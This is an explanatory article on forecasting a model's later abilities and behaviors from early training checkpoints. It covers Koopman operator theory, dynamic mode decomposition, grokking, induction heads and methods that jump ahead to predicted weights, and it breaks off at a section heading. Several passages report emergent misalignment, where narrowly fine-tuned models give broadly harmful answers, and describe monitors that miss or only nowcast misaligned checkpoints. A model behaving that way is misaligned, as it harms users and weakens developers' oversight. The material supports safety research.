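# Forecasting a Model's Later Capabilities and Behaviors from Its Early Training Checkpoints

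## Training as a path through weight space, and what it means to forecast it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, and training is the procedure that sets them. Training changes the weights in small steps, often more than a hundred thousand, and developers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. The sequence of values the weights take during training is the model's training trajectory. Forecasting from early checkpoints means using the beginning of this trajectory to predict where the weights will go, how well the finished model will score on a test, when a particular ability will appear, or whether the model will end up behaving in a way its developers did not want.

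Forecasting could save money, because long training runs are expensive and a developer who could recognize a bad run early could restart it. It also matters for safety, because some abilities appear abruptly. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that undesired or dangerous behavior could appear in the same way.

### What happens in a training step

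Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, characterize a deep learning system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule. The architecture is the fixed arrangement of operations that turns an input into an output once the weights have values. The task takes the form of a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the data. A language model, for example, predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that in fact came next. The learning rule, or optimizer, turns the loss into a change of the weights. In its simplest form, gradient descent, it reads

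w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t))

where w(t) is the list of all weights after t steps, L is the loss, and ∇L is its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The learning rate η sets how far the weights move against that direction.

Computing the gradient on all the data at every step would be too slow, so the optimizer uses a batch, a small random sample. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of language models with 14 million to 410 million weights. Each training run takes 143,000 steps, and each batch holds 1,024 sequences, or slightly over two million tokens. The learning rate rises during a warm-up and then falls along a cosine curve. Each run has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps after that. Researchers can therefore date an event late in a run only to the nearest thousand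 steps. There are ten runs at each of five model sizes, and runs of the same size differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and which data goes into each batch.

Language models usually go through several stages of training. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the optimizer makes high-reward answers more likely.

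### Training as a dynamical system

A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule that produces the next state from the present one. Manojlović, Fonoberova and colleagues (2020), in *Applications of Koopman Mode Analysis to Neural Networks*, write training in this form,

w(t+1) = T(w(t))

where T is the map that the loss and the optimizer together induce on the weights. They study it through the Koopman operator, a linear operator that advances measurements of the system by one step even when T is nonlinear. In their work one application of T covers an epoch, a full pass through the training data. For large language models a single optimizer step is the more natural unit.

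A network with a single weight shows why one might try to predict updates of this form. Suppose the loss is w²/2, so the gradient is w, and the learning rate is 0.1. Each step then multiplies the weight by 0.9. An observer who has seen the values 1, 0.9 and 0.81 can calculate this factor and predict a weight of about 0.35 at step ten.

Real networks are much harder to forecast because their many weights influence one another and T is nonlinear. Simon and colleagues stress that the obstacle is complexity rather than hidden information, since a researcher can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training. T is also noisy. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, includes the batch in the update rule and notes that the map is deterministic when each update uses the full dataset but random when it uses batches. Two runs from identical initial weights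 will drift apart if they train on different batches, so a forecast should give a range of outcomes.

T also changes over time, because the learning rate follows a schedule and the data may change. Suppose the developer of the one-weight network halves the learning rate after step five. The weight at step ten is then 0.46 instead of 0.35. The first five steps are the same either way, so a forecaster who only extrapolates from their checkpoints can't allow for the change without knowing the schedule. Common optimizers such as Adam also keep running averages of past gradients, so a checkpoint with only the weights lacks part of the state that determines the next step.

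How much the noise matters depends on the measure. Van der Wal and colleagues found that overall accuracy varied little between seeds. Only two of their fifty runs fell more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size, and both had shown sudden spikes in the loss. Seeds agreed less on individual test questions. Their agreement settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so two runs with nearly the same score can still differ on many answers.

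### Three events that forecasters study

Grokking is generalization to unseen data that comes long after a model has fitted its training data. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported it in small networks that learned tables of arithmetic operations. For division modulo 97, training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000, but held-out accuracy took close to a million steps to reach that level.

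A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, uses attention heads to move information between positions in a text. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what followed. Olsson and colleagues observed that induction heads form abruptly, early in training, with a visible bump in the loss. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) later found that the time until an induction head forms in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the input length.

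Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behavior that appears after a model is fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced it with incorrect advice on subjects such as health and car maintenance, and with reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models fine-tuned narrowly on medicine, finance and sports gave misaligned answers to prompts outside those domains 27% to 35% of the time.

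### Four things one might forecast

The most literal target is the future weights, with error measured as the distance between the predicted and true points in weight space. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers. They fitted a straight line to the path of each weight, and for over 70% of the weights the line accounted for more than 70% of the variance. This linearity makes extrapolation possible, but a distance in weight space is hard to interpret because an error of a given size may be harmless or ruinous depending on its direction.

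Most users care more about the future loss or a future test score. Loss is an average over many tokens and usually changes smoothly, whereas scores on particular tasks are less regular. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale, and *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) documents tasks on which performance worsens, fluctuates, or jumps. These results compare models of different sizes, not moments within one run, but the same caution applies to forecasts within a run. Loss is a better guide to capability when the pretraining data stay the same, according to work that *Small-Scale Experiments* also cites.

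Forecasting when a model will acquire a specific ability means predicting a training step. The forecast requires a test for the ability and a fixed criterion for passing it, and changing either may change the step.

A smooth loss curve may be of little help in forecasting whether an unwanted behavior will arise at all. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to use the training loss to identify dangerous checkpoints, meaning those with more than 6% misaligned answers. They missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 15.9% of the safe ones. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that within a given narrow fine-tuning, a lower training loss usually went with more misalignment. The two findings are compatible because the loss indicates how much bad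 data the model has absorbed when the data are known to be bad, but good data lower the loss too.

Accurately forecasting one of these targets does not ensure an accurate forecast of another. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed this with Pythia models in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used the same five sizes as the PolyPythias, with ten seeds each, and gave every model a prompt that ran from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8. They counted the ability as present from the first checkpoint at which "9" was the most likely next token. Pretraining loss in such models improves smoothly, but the ability appeared at a different step for each seed, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared. At 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten runs acquired it, on average earlier in the larger models. The probability of the correct token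 stayed very small until it jumped between two neighboring checkpoints. Even a correct extrapolation of the loss for every run would not have shown which of the small models would learn to continue the sequence, or when.

One prompt is a narrow test, but Baherwani and colleagues confirmed the pattern with several, though arrival times varied slightly between them. They also located what the model lacked before the jump. When they copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it, they recovered most of the performance. Such a change can determine whether a model has a specific ability while barely affecting an average over all text. Averages over seeds can hide it too. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) connects abrupt emergence with scores that fall into two clusters across seeds, and the mean of two clusters may not describe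 any actual run.

### Forecast, nowcast and detection after the fact

In a hypothetical training run of 20,000 steps, the developer wants to predict the first step at which the model will pass a copying test. The developer monitors an internal measurement and has set an alarm for when it crosses a threshold. The alarm sounds at step 4,000, and the model first passes the test at step 5,000.

The lead time is the number of steps from alarm to event, here 1,000. This alarm is a forecast because it leaves time to act before the ability appears. An alarm at step 4,950 would be a nowcast, which detects the change as it happens, with almost no lead time. An alarm at step 5,200 would detect the change after the fact, which may still keep a bad model from being released but gives no advance warning. No exact number of steps separates a forecast from a nowcast. For example, a lead of 50 steps is useless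 in practice if the developer evaluates the model only every 100 steps.

A high correlation between alarm times and event times does not show whether an alarm is a forecast or a nowcast, which detects the event as it happens. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, compared two alarms for the arrival of induction in thirty small transformers. Both ranked the runs by arrival time equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.977, but the median lead was 975 steps for an alarm on an internal circuit and 50 steps for an alarm on the training loss. The misalignment monitor that Nghiem and colleagues built from internal activations is also an accurate nowcast. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, it fired before the threshold four times, at the same checkpoint sixteen times and afterwards four times.

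Lead time is easy to get if false alarms are ignored, because an alarm that always sounds at step 1 precedes every event. Testing an alarm therefore requires negative runs, in which the event never happens. If the developer of the invented run trains twenty of these and the alarm sounds in one, the observed false-alarm rate is 5%. Even if the alarm sounded in none of the twenty, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

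Some negative runs are more informative than others. Howe distinguishes runs that stopped too early, runs that learned the wrong structure, and runs built so that the ability could not form, for instance because the training text contained no repetition. An alarm in a run that stopped too early may have correctly predicted an event that would have occurred with more training. False-positive rates per run and per checkpoint can also differ widely. With a false-positive rate of 2% per checkpoint and fifty checkpoints in a run, about 64% of negative runs would contain at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

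A forecast should also state its uncertainty. At step 4,000, the forecaster might give a 90% probability that the event will happen between steps 4,700 and 5,300. The event at step 5,000 falls within that interval, but one correct forecast is little evidence of calibration. The forecaster's 90% intervals are calibrated if, over many runs, about 90% of them contain the event. They should also be narrow enough to be useful, since an interval from step 0 to step 20,000 would contain every event in the run.

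Howe obtains intervals by split-conformal prediction. He uses one group of runs to measure how far the point forecasts miss, makes the interval wide enough to cover the desired share of those misses, and tests it on a separate group of runs. The method relies on the new runs resembling the old ones. If a lower learning rate doubled the gap between alarm and event in the invented run, an alarm at step 4,000 would mean an event at step 6,000, well outside an interval that was well calibrated for the old learning rate.

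## The Koopman operator and dynamic mode decomposition

The one-weight network above was easy to forecast because each step multiplied the weight by the same factor, 0.9. Most training rules are nonlinear, so the weights at one step can't be found by multiplying the previous weights by a single factor. In the 1930s, Bernard Koopman proposed following measurements of a system instead of its state. Some measurements change by a fixed factor at every step even when the rule is nonlinear, and a forecaster who finds them can extrapolate as easily as in the one-weight case. Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) estimates such factors from data, which for a training run are successive checkpoints.

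### A linear operator for a nonlinear rule

A measurement, or observable, is a function g that assigns a number to each possible setting of the weights. The loss is an observable, and so is the value of a single weight. The Koopman operator U turns g into a new observable, namely the value that g will have after one more training step:

U g(w) = g(T(w))

Mezić, Cortés and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman operator theory*, prove that U is linear by writing out this definition. For two observables g and h and two numbers a and b,

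U(a g + b h)(w) = a g(T(w)) + b h(T(w)) = a U g(w) + b U h(w)

The proof doesn't require T to be linear, because both observables are evaluated at the same point, T(w). Suppose a network has one weight, the loss w⁴/4 and a learning rate of 0.1, so that T(w) = w − 0.1w³. T takes a weight of 1 to 0.9 and a weight of 2 to 1.2, so doubling the weight does not double the result. But after a training step from any starting weight, the observable 2w is still twice the observable w.

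In this example, predicting w one step ahead with a linear rule requires w³ as well as w. Predicting w³ requires w⁵, w⁷ and w⁹, and these require still higher powers, without end. This is why the Koopman operator usually acts on an infinite-dimensional space. A finite matrix can replace the operator exactly only on a finite set of observables that is closed, meaning that the next value of each observable is a linear combination of the present values of the set. *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems* (2021) relates the search for such a set to the search for coordinates in which the nonlinear dynamics look linear.

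### What the eigenvalues mean for training

An eigenfunction φ is an observable that each training step multiplies by a fixed number λ, its eigenvalue. After t steps its value is λᵗ times the initial value. If the weights can be written as a combination of eigenfunctions, the whole training trajectory follows from the starting point:

w(t) = Σⱼ λⱼᵗ φⱼ(w(0)) vⱼ

Here vⱼ is a Koopman mode, a vector with one entry per weight that gives the direction this component moves in. The number φⱼ(w(0)) is the component's initial size. The general formula from Mezić and colleagues also includes a term for the continuous spectrum, which captures chaotic motion that no sum of modes can describe.

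Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) give the usual interpretation of the complex eigenvalues in *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*. A mode decays if its eigenvalue lies inside the unit circle, grows if it lies outside, and persists or oscillates if it lies on the circle. The eigenvalue's angle gives the frequency of oscillation. In training, an eigenvalue of exactly 1 corresponds to the part of the weights that stays constant, and the decaying modes make up the weights' remaining distance from that part. A mode with an eigenvalue of 0.9 shrinks by half in about seven steps, while one with an eigenvalue of 0.99 takes about 69.

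Manojlović and colleagues call training stable if every eigenvalue other than 1 lies inside the unit circle, in which case the slowest-decaying mode sets the rate of convergence. They trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits for 1,000 epochs and computed eigenvalues from the weights over the first 50, 100 and 500 epochs. After 50 epochs, the important eigenvalues included a cluster near 0, which fits the rapid early drop in the loss. With more epochs, important eigenvalues appeared near 1. Manojlović and colleagues take this as a sign that the weights are nearing a fixed point, and propose using it to decide when to stop training. But the cluster near 1 appears only after training has begun to slow, and it doesn't show whether the weights are nearing a good solution. In some of these runs, the test loss was rising as the network memorized its training images.

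Their pruning experiment comes closer to a forecast. After 100 epochs they reconstructed the weights from the mode with eigenvalue 1 and any modes with larger coefficients, then zeroed every weight that was small in this reconstruction. This zeroed about 75% of the weights, yet the network went on to reach a similar training loss and a lower test loss. The persistent part of the fit therefore contained useful information about the solution, but the experiment measured only the loss and did not compare predicted weights with actual ones.

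A run can have an eigenvalue outside the unit circle without diverging. In gradient descent with learning rate η, if the loss has curvature h in some direction, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηh. Linear theory therefore predicts growing oscillations once h exceeds 2/η. Farid found several curvatures 5% to 14% above this limit in a small transformer, but the run did not diverge because the curvature along the step it actually took stayed at the limit.

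Kim and colleagues found a similar gap when they applied DMD to a different sequence, the internal values that pass from one layer of a transformer to the next. Before training began, they used the share of eigenvalues near the unit circle to predict divergence, which they defined as a loss above 50 or a gradient norm above 500. In a random pair of one diverging and one stable configuration, the diverging one had the larger share 99.5% of the time. The share of eigenvalues outside the circle was harder to interpret, because one common transformer design had some there but never diverged. The method can thus flag a bad configuration before the first training step, but it predicts whether training will break down, not whether the model will gain an ability.

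### Dynamic mode decomposition step by step

DMD fits a matrix A that maps each checkpoint to the next as accurately as possible. The procedure below follows *On Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (Tu, Rowley and colleagues, 2013).

1. Take checkpoints w(0), w(1), …, w(m) at equal intervals and arrange them as columns of two matrices, W = [w(0) … w(m−1)] and W′ = [w(1) … w(m)]. W′ is W shifted by one step, so the task is to find A with AW ≈ W′.
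2. Compute the singular value decomposition W ≈ PΣQᵀ, keeping only the r largest singular values. The r columns of P are the directions in weight space that best summarize the checkpoints. In *Predictive Accuracy of Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2019), r is likewise a setting that the analyst must choose.
3. Form the reduced operator Ã = PᵀW′QΣ⁻¹, an r × r matrix that describes how a step acts within those directions.
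4. Find the eigenvalues λ and eigenvectors y of Ã.
5. Turn each eigenvector into a mode in the full weight space, v = (1/λ)W′QΣ⁻¹y.
6. Choose coefficients bⱼ so that the modes add up to the first checkpoint as closely as possible. The prediction for step t is then w(t) ≈ Σⱼ bⱼλⱼᵗvⱼ.

The reduced operator makes the method computationally feasible. For a Pythia model with 410 million weights, A would have about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ entries. Counting the one from before training, 144 of the model's public checkpoints are evenly spaced, so Ã has at most 143 rows and columns.

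Having so few checkpoints also makes a good fit uninformative. Tu and colleagues show that when the columns of W are linearly independent, some matrix A reproduces W′ exactly, even if the data came from nonlinear dynamics. With millions of weights and a hundred checkpoints, this condition almost always holds. DMD without truncation will then fit past checkpoints perfectly whether or not it can predict later ones, so it can be tested only on checkpoints left out of the fit.

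Such a test needs a baseline, and the simplest is persistence, the prediction that nothing will change. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, compared DMD with persistence on small transformers that learned modular addition. They applied DMD to 19 numbers summarizing how much probability the model gave to the correct answers. In the setting where the models grokked, DMD's relative error one step ahead was 0.28, compared with 0.38 for persistence. They also advise against interpreting the eigenvalues for any stretch of training where DMD reconstructs the data poorly.

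Predicting n steps ahead raises each eigenvalue to the nth power, so a model that is accurate one step ahead can be inaccurate over a long horizon. If the true eigenvalue is 0.999 and the estimate is 1.001, the error after one step is only 0.2% of the component's initial size. After 1,000 steps, the true component has shrunk to 0.37 times its initial size, while the predicted one has grown to 2.72 times.

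### A worked example

For a network with one weight w, the loss (w − 1)²/2 and a learning rate of 0.4, gradient descent gives the update rule w′ = 0.6w + 0.4. Starting from 0, the weight takes the values 0, 0.4, 0.64 and 0.784, and then approaches 1. A forecaster who has these four values wants to predict the weight at step 10.

If the only observable is the weight itself, DMD fits w′ = λw. Least squares gives

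λ = (0 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.64 × 0.784) / (0² + 0.4² + 0.64²) ≈ 1.33

Seven steps after 0.784, the fit predicts a weight of about 5.8, but the true value is 0.994. The eigenvalue also lies outside the unit circle, so the fit wrongly predicts runaway growth in a run that is converging smoothly. The fit fails because multiplying 0 by λ gives 0, whereas the weight moved from 0 to 0.4. In the terms of Tu and colleagues, such data are not linearly consistent, and DMD may then give either meaningful or misleading results.

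Adding the constant 1 as a second observable solves the problem. The pair (w, 1) follows an exactly linear rule, whose matrix has rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0, 1) and eigenvalues 0.6 and 1. The eigenfunction for eigenvalue 1 is the constant, and the one for 0.6 is w − 1, the signed distance from the final value. The fit gives w(t) = 1 − 0.6ᵗ, which is 0.994 at step 10.

A forecaster could also use the previous value of the weight as the second observable. The four data points then determine the rule w(t+1) = 1.6w(t) − 0.6w(t−1), which has the same eigenvalues, 0.6 and 1. Such observables, called time delays, are common in applications because past values can partly stand in for unrecorded quantities, such as an optimizer's running averages.

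An eigenvalue therefore depends on the chosen observables as well as on the training run, so correct fits can give different eigenvalues. Mezić and colleagues prove that the product of two eigenfunctions is an eigenfunction whose eigenvalue is the product of theirs. In the example, (w − 1)² has the eigenvalue 0.36, so a forecaster who monitors the loss will find a faster decay than one who monitors the weight. Small errors in the data can also grow in the forecast. If the last recorded value were 0.794 instead of 0.784, the fit with a constant would predict about 1.02 at step 10, an error of about 0.03.

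### Comparing two training runs by their eigenvalues

*Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics* (Redman, Bello-Rivas et al., NeurIPS 2024) uses Koopman eigenvalues to determine whether two training processes are equivalent. Comparing weights directly is not enough, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its function. Comparing losses is not enough either, because networks of different sizes can have different losses while following the same kind of dynamics.

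Their criterion is topological conjugacy. Two rules T₁ and T₂ are conjugate if there is a smooth, invertible change of coordinates h such that

h(T₁(w)) = T₂(h(w))

Two update rules are conjugate if taking a step and then changing coordinates gives the same result as changing coordinates and then taking a step. For instance, the rule w′ = 0.6w + 0.4 is conjugate to v′ = 0.6v through the change v = w − 1. Redman and colleagues rely on a theorem that two rules near stable fixed points are conjugate if and only if they have the same Koopman eigenvalues. Reordering hidden units does not affect these eigenvalues.

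Eigenvalues estimated from finite, noisy data never match exactly, so comparing two runs requires a distance between their sets of eigenvalues. Redman and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, pairing each eigenvalue from one run with one from the other to minimize the total distance between partners. To judge whether a distance is large, they shuffle the sets 100 times by randomly swapping partners between them. If the sets truly differ, swapping mixes them and brings them closer, so few shuffles produce a distance as large as the original.

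Redman and colleagues first tested the method on online mirror descent and online gradient descent, two optimizers known to be conjugate, meaning that a change of variables turns one into the other. Their trajectories and losses still look different. The researchers ran both on a simple function of two variables for 100 steps from each of 25 starting points. The two optimizers' eigenvalues overlapped closely, and 25% of the shuffles had a distance at least as large as the true one. For the bisection method, which is not conjugate to either optimizer, 0% did.

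Results on neural networks were less clear. Eigenvalues looked different for networks with 5 and 40 hidden units and more alike for those with 10 and 40, but the shuffle test found no significant difference for either pair. The evidence was stronger for two image networks, LeNet and ResNet-20. Their eigenvalues differed in each of the first four windows of 100 steps, and at most 4% of shuffles produced a distance at least as large as the true one.

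### Whether the grokking comparison amounts to a forecast

In the experiment most relevant to forecasting, Redman and colleagues compared two groups of small transformers trained on modular addition. In one group the weights could change freely, and the models grokked. In the other, the researchers held the overall size of the weights fixed, and training and test accuracy rose at about the same time, so the models generalized without the delay that defines grokking.

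Redman and colleagues trained 20 seeds in each group and repeated each seed from ten slightly perturbed starting points. They kept ten principal directions from the last layer's weights, added 32 time delays, and computed ten Koopman modes. The constrained models had a pair of complex eigenvalues on the unit circle, while the models that grokked had a pair outside it. They suggest that the constraint makes training more stable.

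The comparison used only the first 100 training steps, when the two groups still had similar test losses. Their training losses differed more, so Redman and colleagues repeated the analysis with 200 steps for the constrained group. This brought the training losses closer together, but the eigenvalues still differed. Because the calculation used no data from the grokking period, the eigenvalues could be computed early enough to serve as a forecast, and Redman and colleagues suggest that it might be possible to identify grokking before it happens.

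However, the experiment does not show that early eigenvalues can forecast grokking. The two groups differed from the first step in a setting the experimenters chose, and fixing the size of the weights may change the early eigenvalues whether or not grokking follows. A developer who already knows the setting gains nothing from detecting it in the eigenvalues. A more useful experiment would compare runs with identical settings, some of which grok early, some late and some not at all within the available steps. Redman and colleagues compared the spectra of the two groups and did not make predictions for individual runs. *Shedding Light on the Blackbox* (Redman, 2025) later listed several uses of Koopman theory in training, including comparing runs, pruning and learning better optimizers, but did not include a test of such a forecast.

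Compute is another obstacle. Training ten perturbed copies takes little compute for a one-layer transformer, and may take little for the first 100 steps of a larger one. But if the informative period turned out to be longer, a developer would have to do much of the training run ten times.

### How real training breaks the assumptions

DMD gives reliable long-range predictions only if the training rule stays fixed, the checkpoints reveal all the important directions, noise is small, and the weights do not enter a new regime. All of these conditions are hard to meet when training a large model.

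Dogra and Redman (2020) explicitly assume the first condition, that T does not depend on time, in *Optimizing Neural Networks via Koopman Operator Theory*. In one experiment on speeding up training, they used the same batch at every step and let the learning rate decay only slightly. In ordinary training, T changes, and the eigenvalues change with it. Halving the learning rate in the worked example moves the eigenvalue from 0.6 to 0.8. This is easy to correct for if the schedule is known, because the eigenvalue in that example is 1 minus the learning rate. A change in the data is harder to allow for because it alters the loss itself.

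Noise comes mainly from the random choice of batches. Mezić and colleagues describe a version of the Koopman operator for random systems that predicts the expected value of an observable. Redman and colleagues acknowledge that their expansion does not strictly hold for training on random batches, and interpret their eigenvalues as describing average dynamics. An average helps when runs scatter around a common path, but not when they split into distinct groups, as when some small Pythia models learned to continue a sequence and others did not. Tu and colleagues reduce noise in experimental data by combining several runs, but the developer of a large model often has only one run.

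DMD needs checkpoints that cover enough directions, as well as enough checkpoints, because in its usual form it can predict movement only within the span of the checkpoints it is fitted to. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, derive a limit on accuracy from this. They define R as the length of the part of the future movement that lies outside the span of recent updates, divided by the length of the whole movement. The cosine between the predicted and true directions, which is 1 when they match exactly, cannot exceed √(1 − R²). When R is 0.8, the highest possible cosine is 0.6.

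They measured how predictable training is in 30 combinations of image models and optimizers and in Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million weights. They used five past updates to predict the total movement over the next five, counting each epoch as one update for the image models and every 1,000 steps as one for Pythia. Biases and normalization weights, which make up a small part of a model, were easier to predict with DMD than the large weight matrices in all 32 comparisons. The matrices as a whole were largely unpredictable, though they contained small groups of predictable weights. The weights in these groups changed during training, so a forecaster can't identify them once and keep using them. With Pythia updates spaced 1,000 steps apart, these results are little evidence about predictions a few steps ahead, but useful warning would have to come from long-range forecasts.

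The most serious problem for forecasting abrupt changes is that training can enter a new regime. Dogra and Redman justify a linear description with the Hartman–Grobman theorem, by which nonlinear dynamics near a suitable fixed point are equivalent to linear ones. Later work extends this to the fixed point's whole basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it. Early in training, the weights may not yet be in the basin where they will end up. Redman and colleagues found results consistent with this in their two image networks. The first 100 steps had the most distinctive eigenvalues, and the dynamics became similar from one window of training steps to the next only after about 700 steps, so a fit to the first window would have described dynamics that soon disappeared.

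DMD can sometimes forecast an abrupt change. Suppose the change comes from a mode that starts training at a size of one millionth and grows by 1% per step. The mode reaches a size of 1 after about 1,400 steps. If batch noise hides everything smaller than a thousandth, the mode becomes detectable after about 700 steps, which leaves about 700 steps of warning. But if the change begins only when the weights reach a region where a new direction becomes unstable, the earlier checkpoints contain no growing mode to detect.

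## Shortening training by predicting future weights

A developer who could reliably predict future weights could skip part of training by setting the weights to their predicted values. Several research groups have tried this by training a network normally for a while, fitting a model to its recent checkpoints, jumping to the weights that model predicts, and then resuming normal training. These experiments usually test only indirectly how far ahead weights are predictable, because most researchers judge a jump by the loss after it rather than by its distance from the weights that normal training would have reached.

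### First attempts with Koopman methods

In *Accelerating training in artificial neural networks with dynamic mode decomposition*, Tano, Portwood and Ragusa (2020) trained a network with about 2.9 million weights to predict the concentration of an air pollutant at 2,670 points from six quantities, such as wind speed. They recorded the weights over 14 steps, fitted DMD to each layer separately, and jumped to the weights it predicted for 55 steps later. Then they trained normally for another 14 steps and jumped again. This schedule allows about 214 jumps in a run of 3,000 epochs.

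After the same number of epochs, the network's mean squared error was about 100 times lower than with the Adam optimizer alone, on both training and held-out data, but the run took 1.41 times as long. The expected factor, based on the number of arithmetic operations, was only 1.07. Much of the extra time went into copying weights out of the network and back. The jumps therefore save time only if Adam alone would need more than 1.41 times as many epochs to reach the same error. For the method in its current form, Tano and colleagues suggest stopping after a few hundred iterations, because the jumps helped most at the start and less once the error was small.

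They chose to record 14 steps and jump 55 after trying 2 to 20 recorded steps and jumps of 5 to 100 steps. For each setting, they divided the error after a jump by the error before it and averaged over the run. This ratio fell as jumps got longer, then rose again beyond a certain length, however many steps they had recorded. They attribute this to DMD following the direction of the recorded steps after that direction has stopped being a good guide. The best length depends on the problem, and a developer would have to find it by trial, which also takes compute.

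Dogra and Redman came closer to testing a forecast because they compared predicted weights with the ones that normal training reached. Their main network had only about 150 weights and solved differential equations from physics. They fitted a separate operator to the weights entering each node, at most 11 numbers, using 10,000 successive steps. With so much data for so few weights, a perfect fit is not guaranteed, whereas it is when DMD has a hundred checkpoints of a large model. Separate operators ignore how the weights of different nodes influence one another, but Dogra and Redman argue that this does little harm once the weights are near a minimum of the loss.

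With the Adadelta optimizer, the median prediction error was 0.0044 of the distance the weight moved, but this covers only the ten best-predicted of 25 networks. The conditions were also unusually easy. This was the fixed-batch experiment mentioned earlier, so there was no batch noise, and Dogra and Redman fitted the operators on steps 35,000 to 45,000 of a 60,000-step run, by which time most weights were moving in nearly straight lines.

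For 24 of the 25 networks, the loss after the jump was also close to the loss after the same number of Adadelta steps, and computing the jump was typically 141 times faster than running those steps. Adam was harder to imitate, with the jump lowering the loss in 84% of runs and the median jump equivalent to 85% of the Adam steps it replaced.

These speedups apply only to the predicted part of the run. Even if the last 15,000 steps had taken no time, the whole run would have been only a quarter shorter. In a second experiment, Dogra and Redman trained a handwritten-digit classifier on ordinary random batches. They fitted operators to epochs 3 to 5 and predicted the next two epochs 15 times faster than Adadelta could compute them, which would shorten a seven-epoch run by about 27%. The weights did not move in straight lines here, and the predictions followed their general trend but not the noise.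 In both experiments, Dogra and Redman predicted a late stretch of training from the stretch just before it, so neither shows that the first checkpoints are enough to predict the last.

### Predictive Differential Training

Later attempts to apply such jumps to larger networks often failed. In *Predictive Differential Training Guided by Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) repeated Tano and colleagues' approach on image classifiers with two, four and six layers, and found that it stopped working as the networks grew. Their own method, Predictive Differential Training (PDT), predicts every weight but uses only some of the predictions.

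PDT keeps the weights from the last five epochs. After each further epoch of normal training, it fits DMD to these five checkpoints and predicts the weights τ epochs ahead, usually with τ = 5. Five checkpoints give only four successive pairs, so DMD has at most four modes to describe how millions of weights move, and it will fit some weights much better than others.

PDT therefore tests each weight separately. Let sⱼ be the change that the optimizer made to weight j in the latest epoch, and let pⱼ(k) be the change that DMD predicts for the next k epochs. The first test concerns size:

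|sⱼ| < |pⱼ(τ)| ≤ τ|sⱼ|

The predicted change must be larger than one epoch's change, since otherwise the jump would gain nothing. It must also be no larger than τ times that change. The second test concerns direction:

sign pⱼ(k) = sign sⱼ for every k from 1 to τ

At every epoch of the jump, the predicted value must differ from the present value in the same direction as the optimizer's latest change. Suppose a weight rose by 0.02 in the latest epoch and τ is 5. PDT would accept a predicted rise of 0.06, but it would reject a rise of 0.15 as too large and a fall of 0.06 as being in the wrong direction. PDT sets each weight that passes both tests to its predicted value and leaves the rest at the values the optimizer gave them. Normal training then continues from these weights.

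Wang and colleagues measured how long PDT took to match the best training loss and the best validation accuracy (accuracy on held-out images) that normal training reached. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small images in ten categories, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. ViT stands for vision transformer, a transformer that classifies images.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Dataset | Time saved, training loss | Time saved, validation accuracy |
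|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 3.9 | CIFAR-10 | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| AlexNet | 57 | CIFAR-10 | 37.0% | 34.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | ImageNet | 19.4% | 24.1% |
| ViT-Base | 86.4 | ImageNet | 10.2% | 17.9% |
| ViT-Huge | 632 | ImageNet | 9.9% | 10.9% |

For ViT-Huge, PDT saved about 20 hours out of the 8.4 days needed to reach the training loss, including the time spent making predictions. On ViT-Base, PDT increased the time per epoch by 0.11% and peak memory by 26%, mainly to store checkpoints and perform calculations on them.

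PDT's savings shrink on large, realistic tasks, but the table doesn't show how much of this is due to network size, because the networks also differ in dataset and optimizer. The two networks with the largest savings learned the easier dataset and used plain gradient descent, while the other three used momentum or AdamW, a variant of Adam. AlexNet also has more than twice as many weights as ResNet-50, yet PDT saved a larger share of its training time.

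### Why unfiltered predictions diverge

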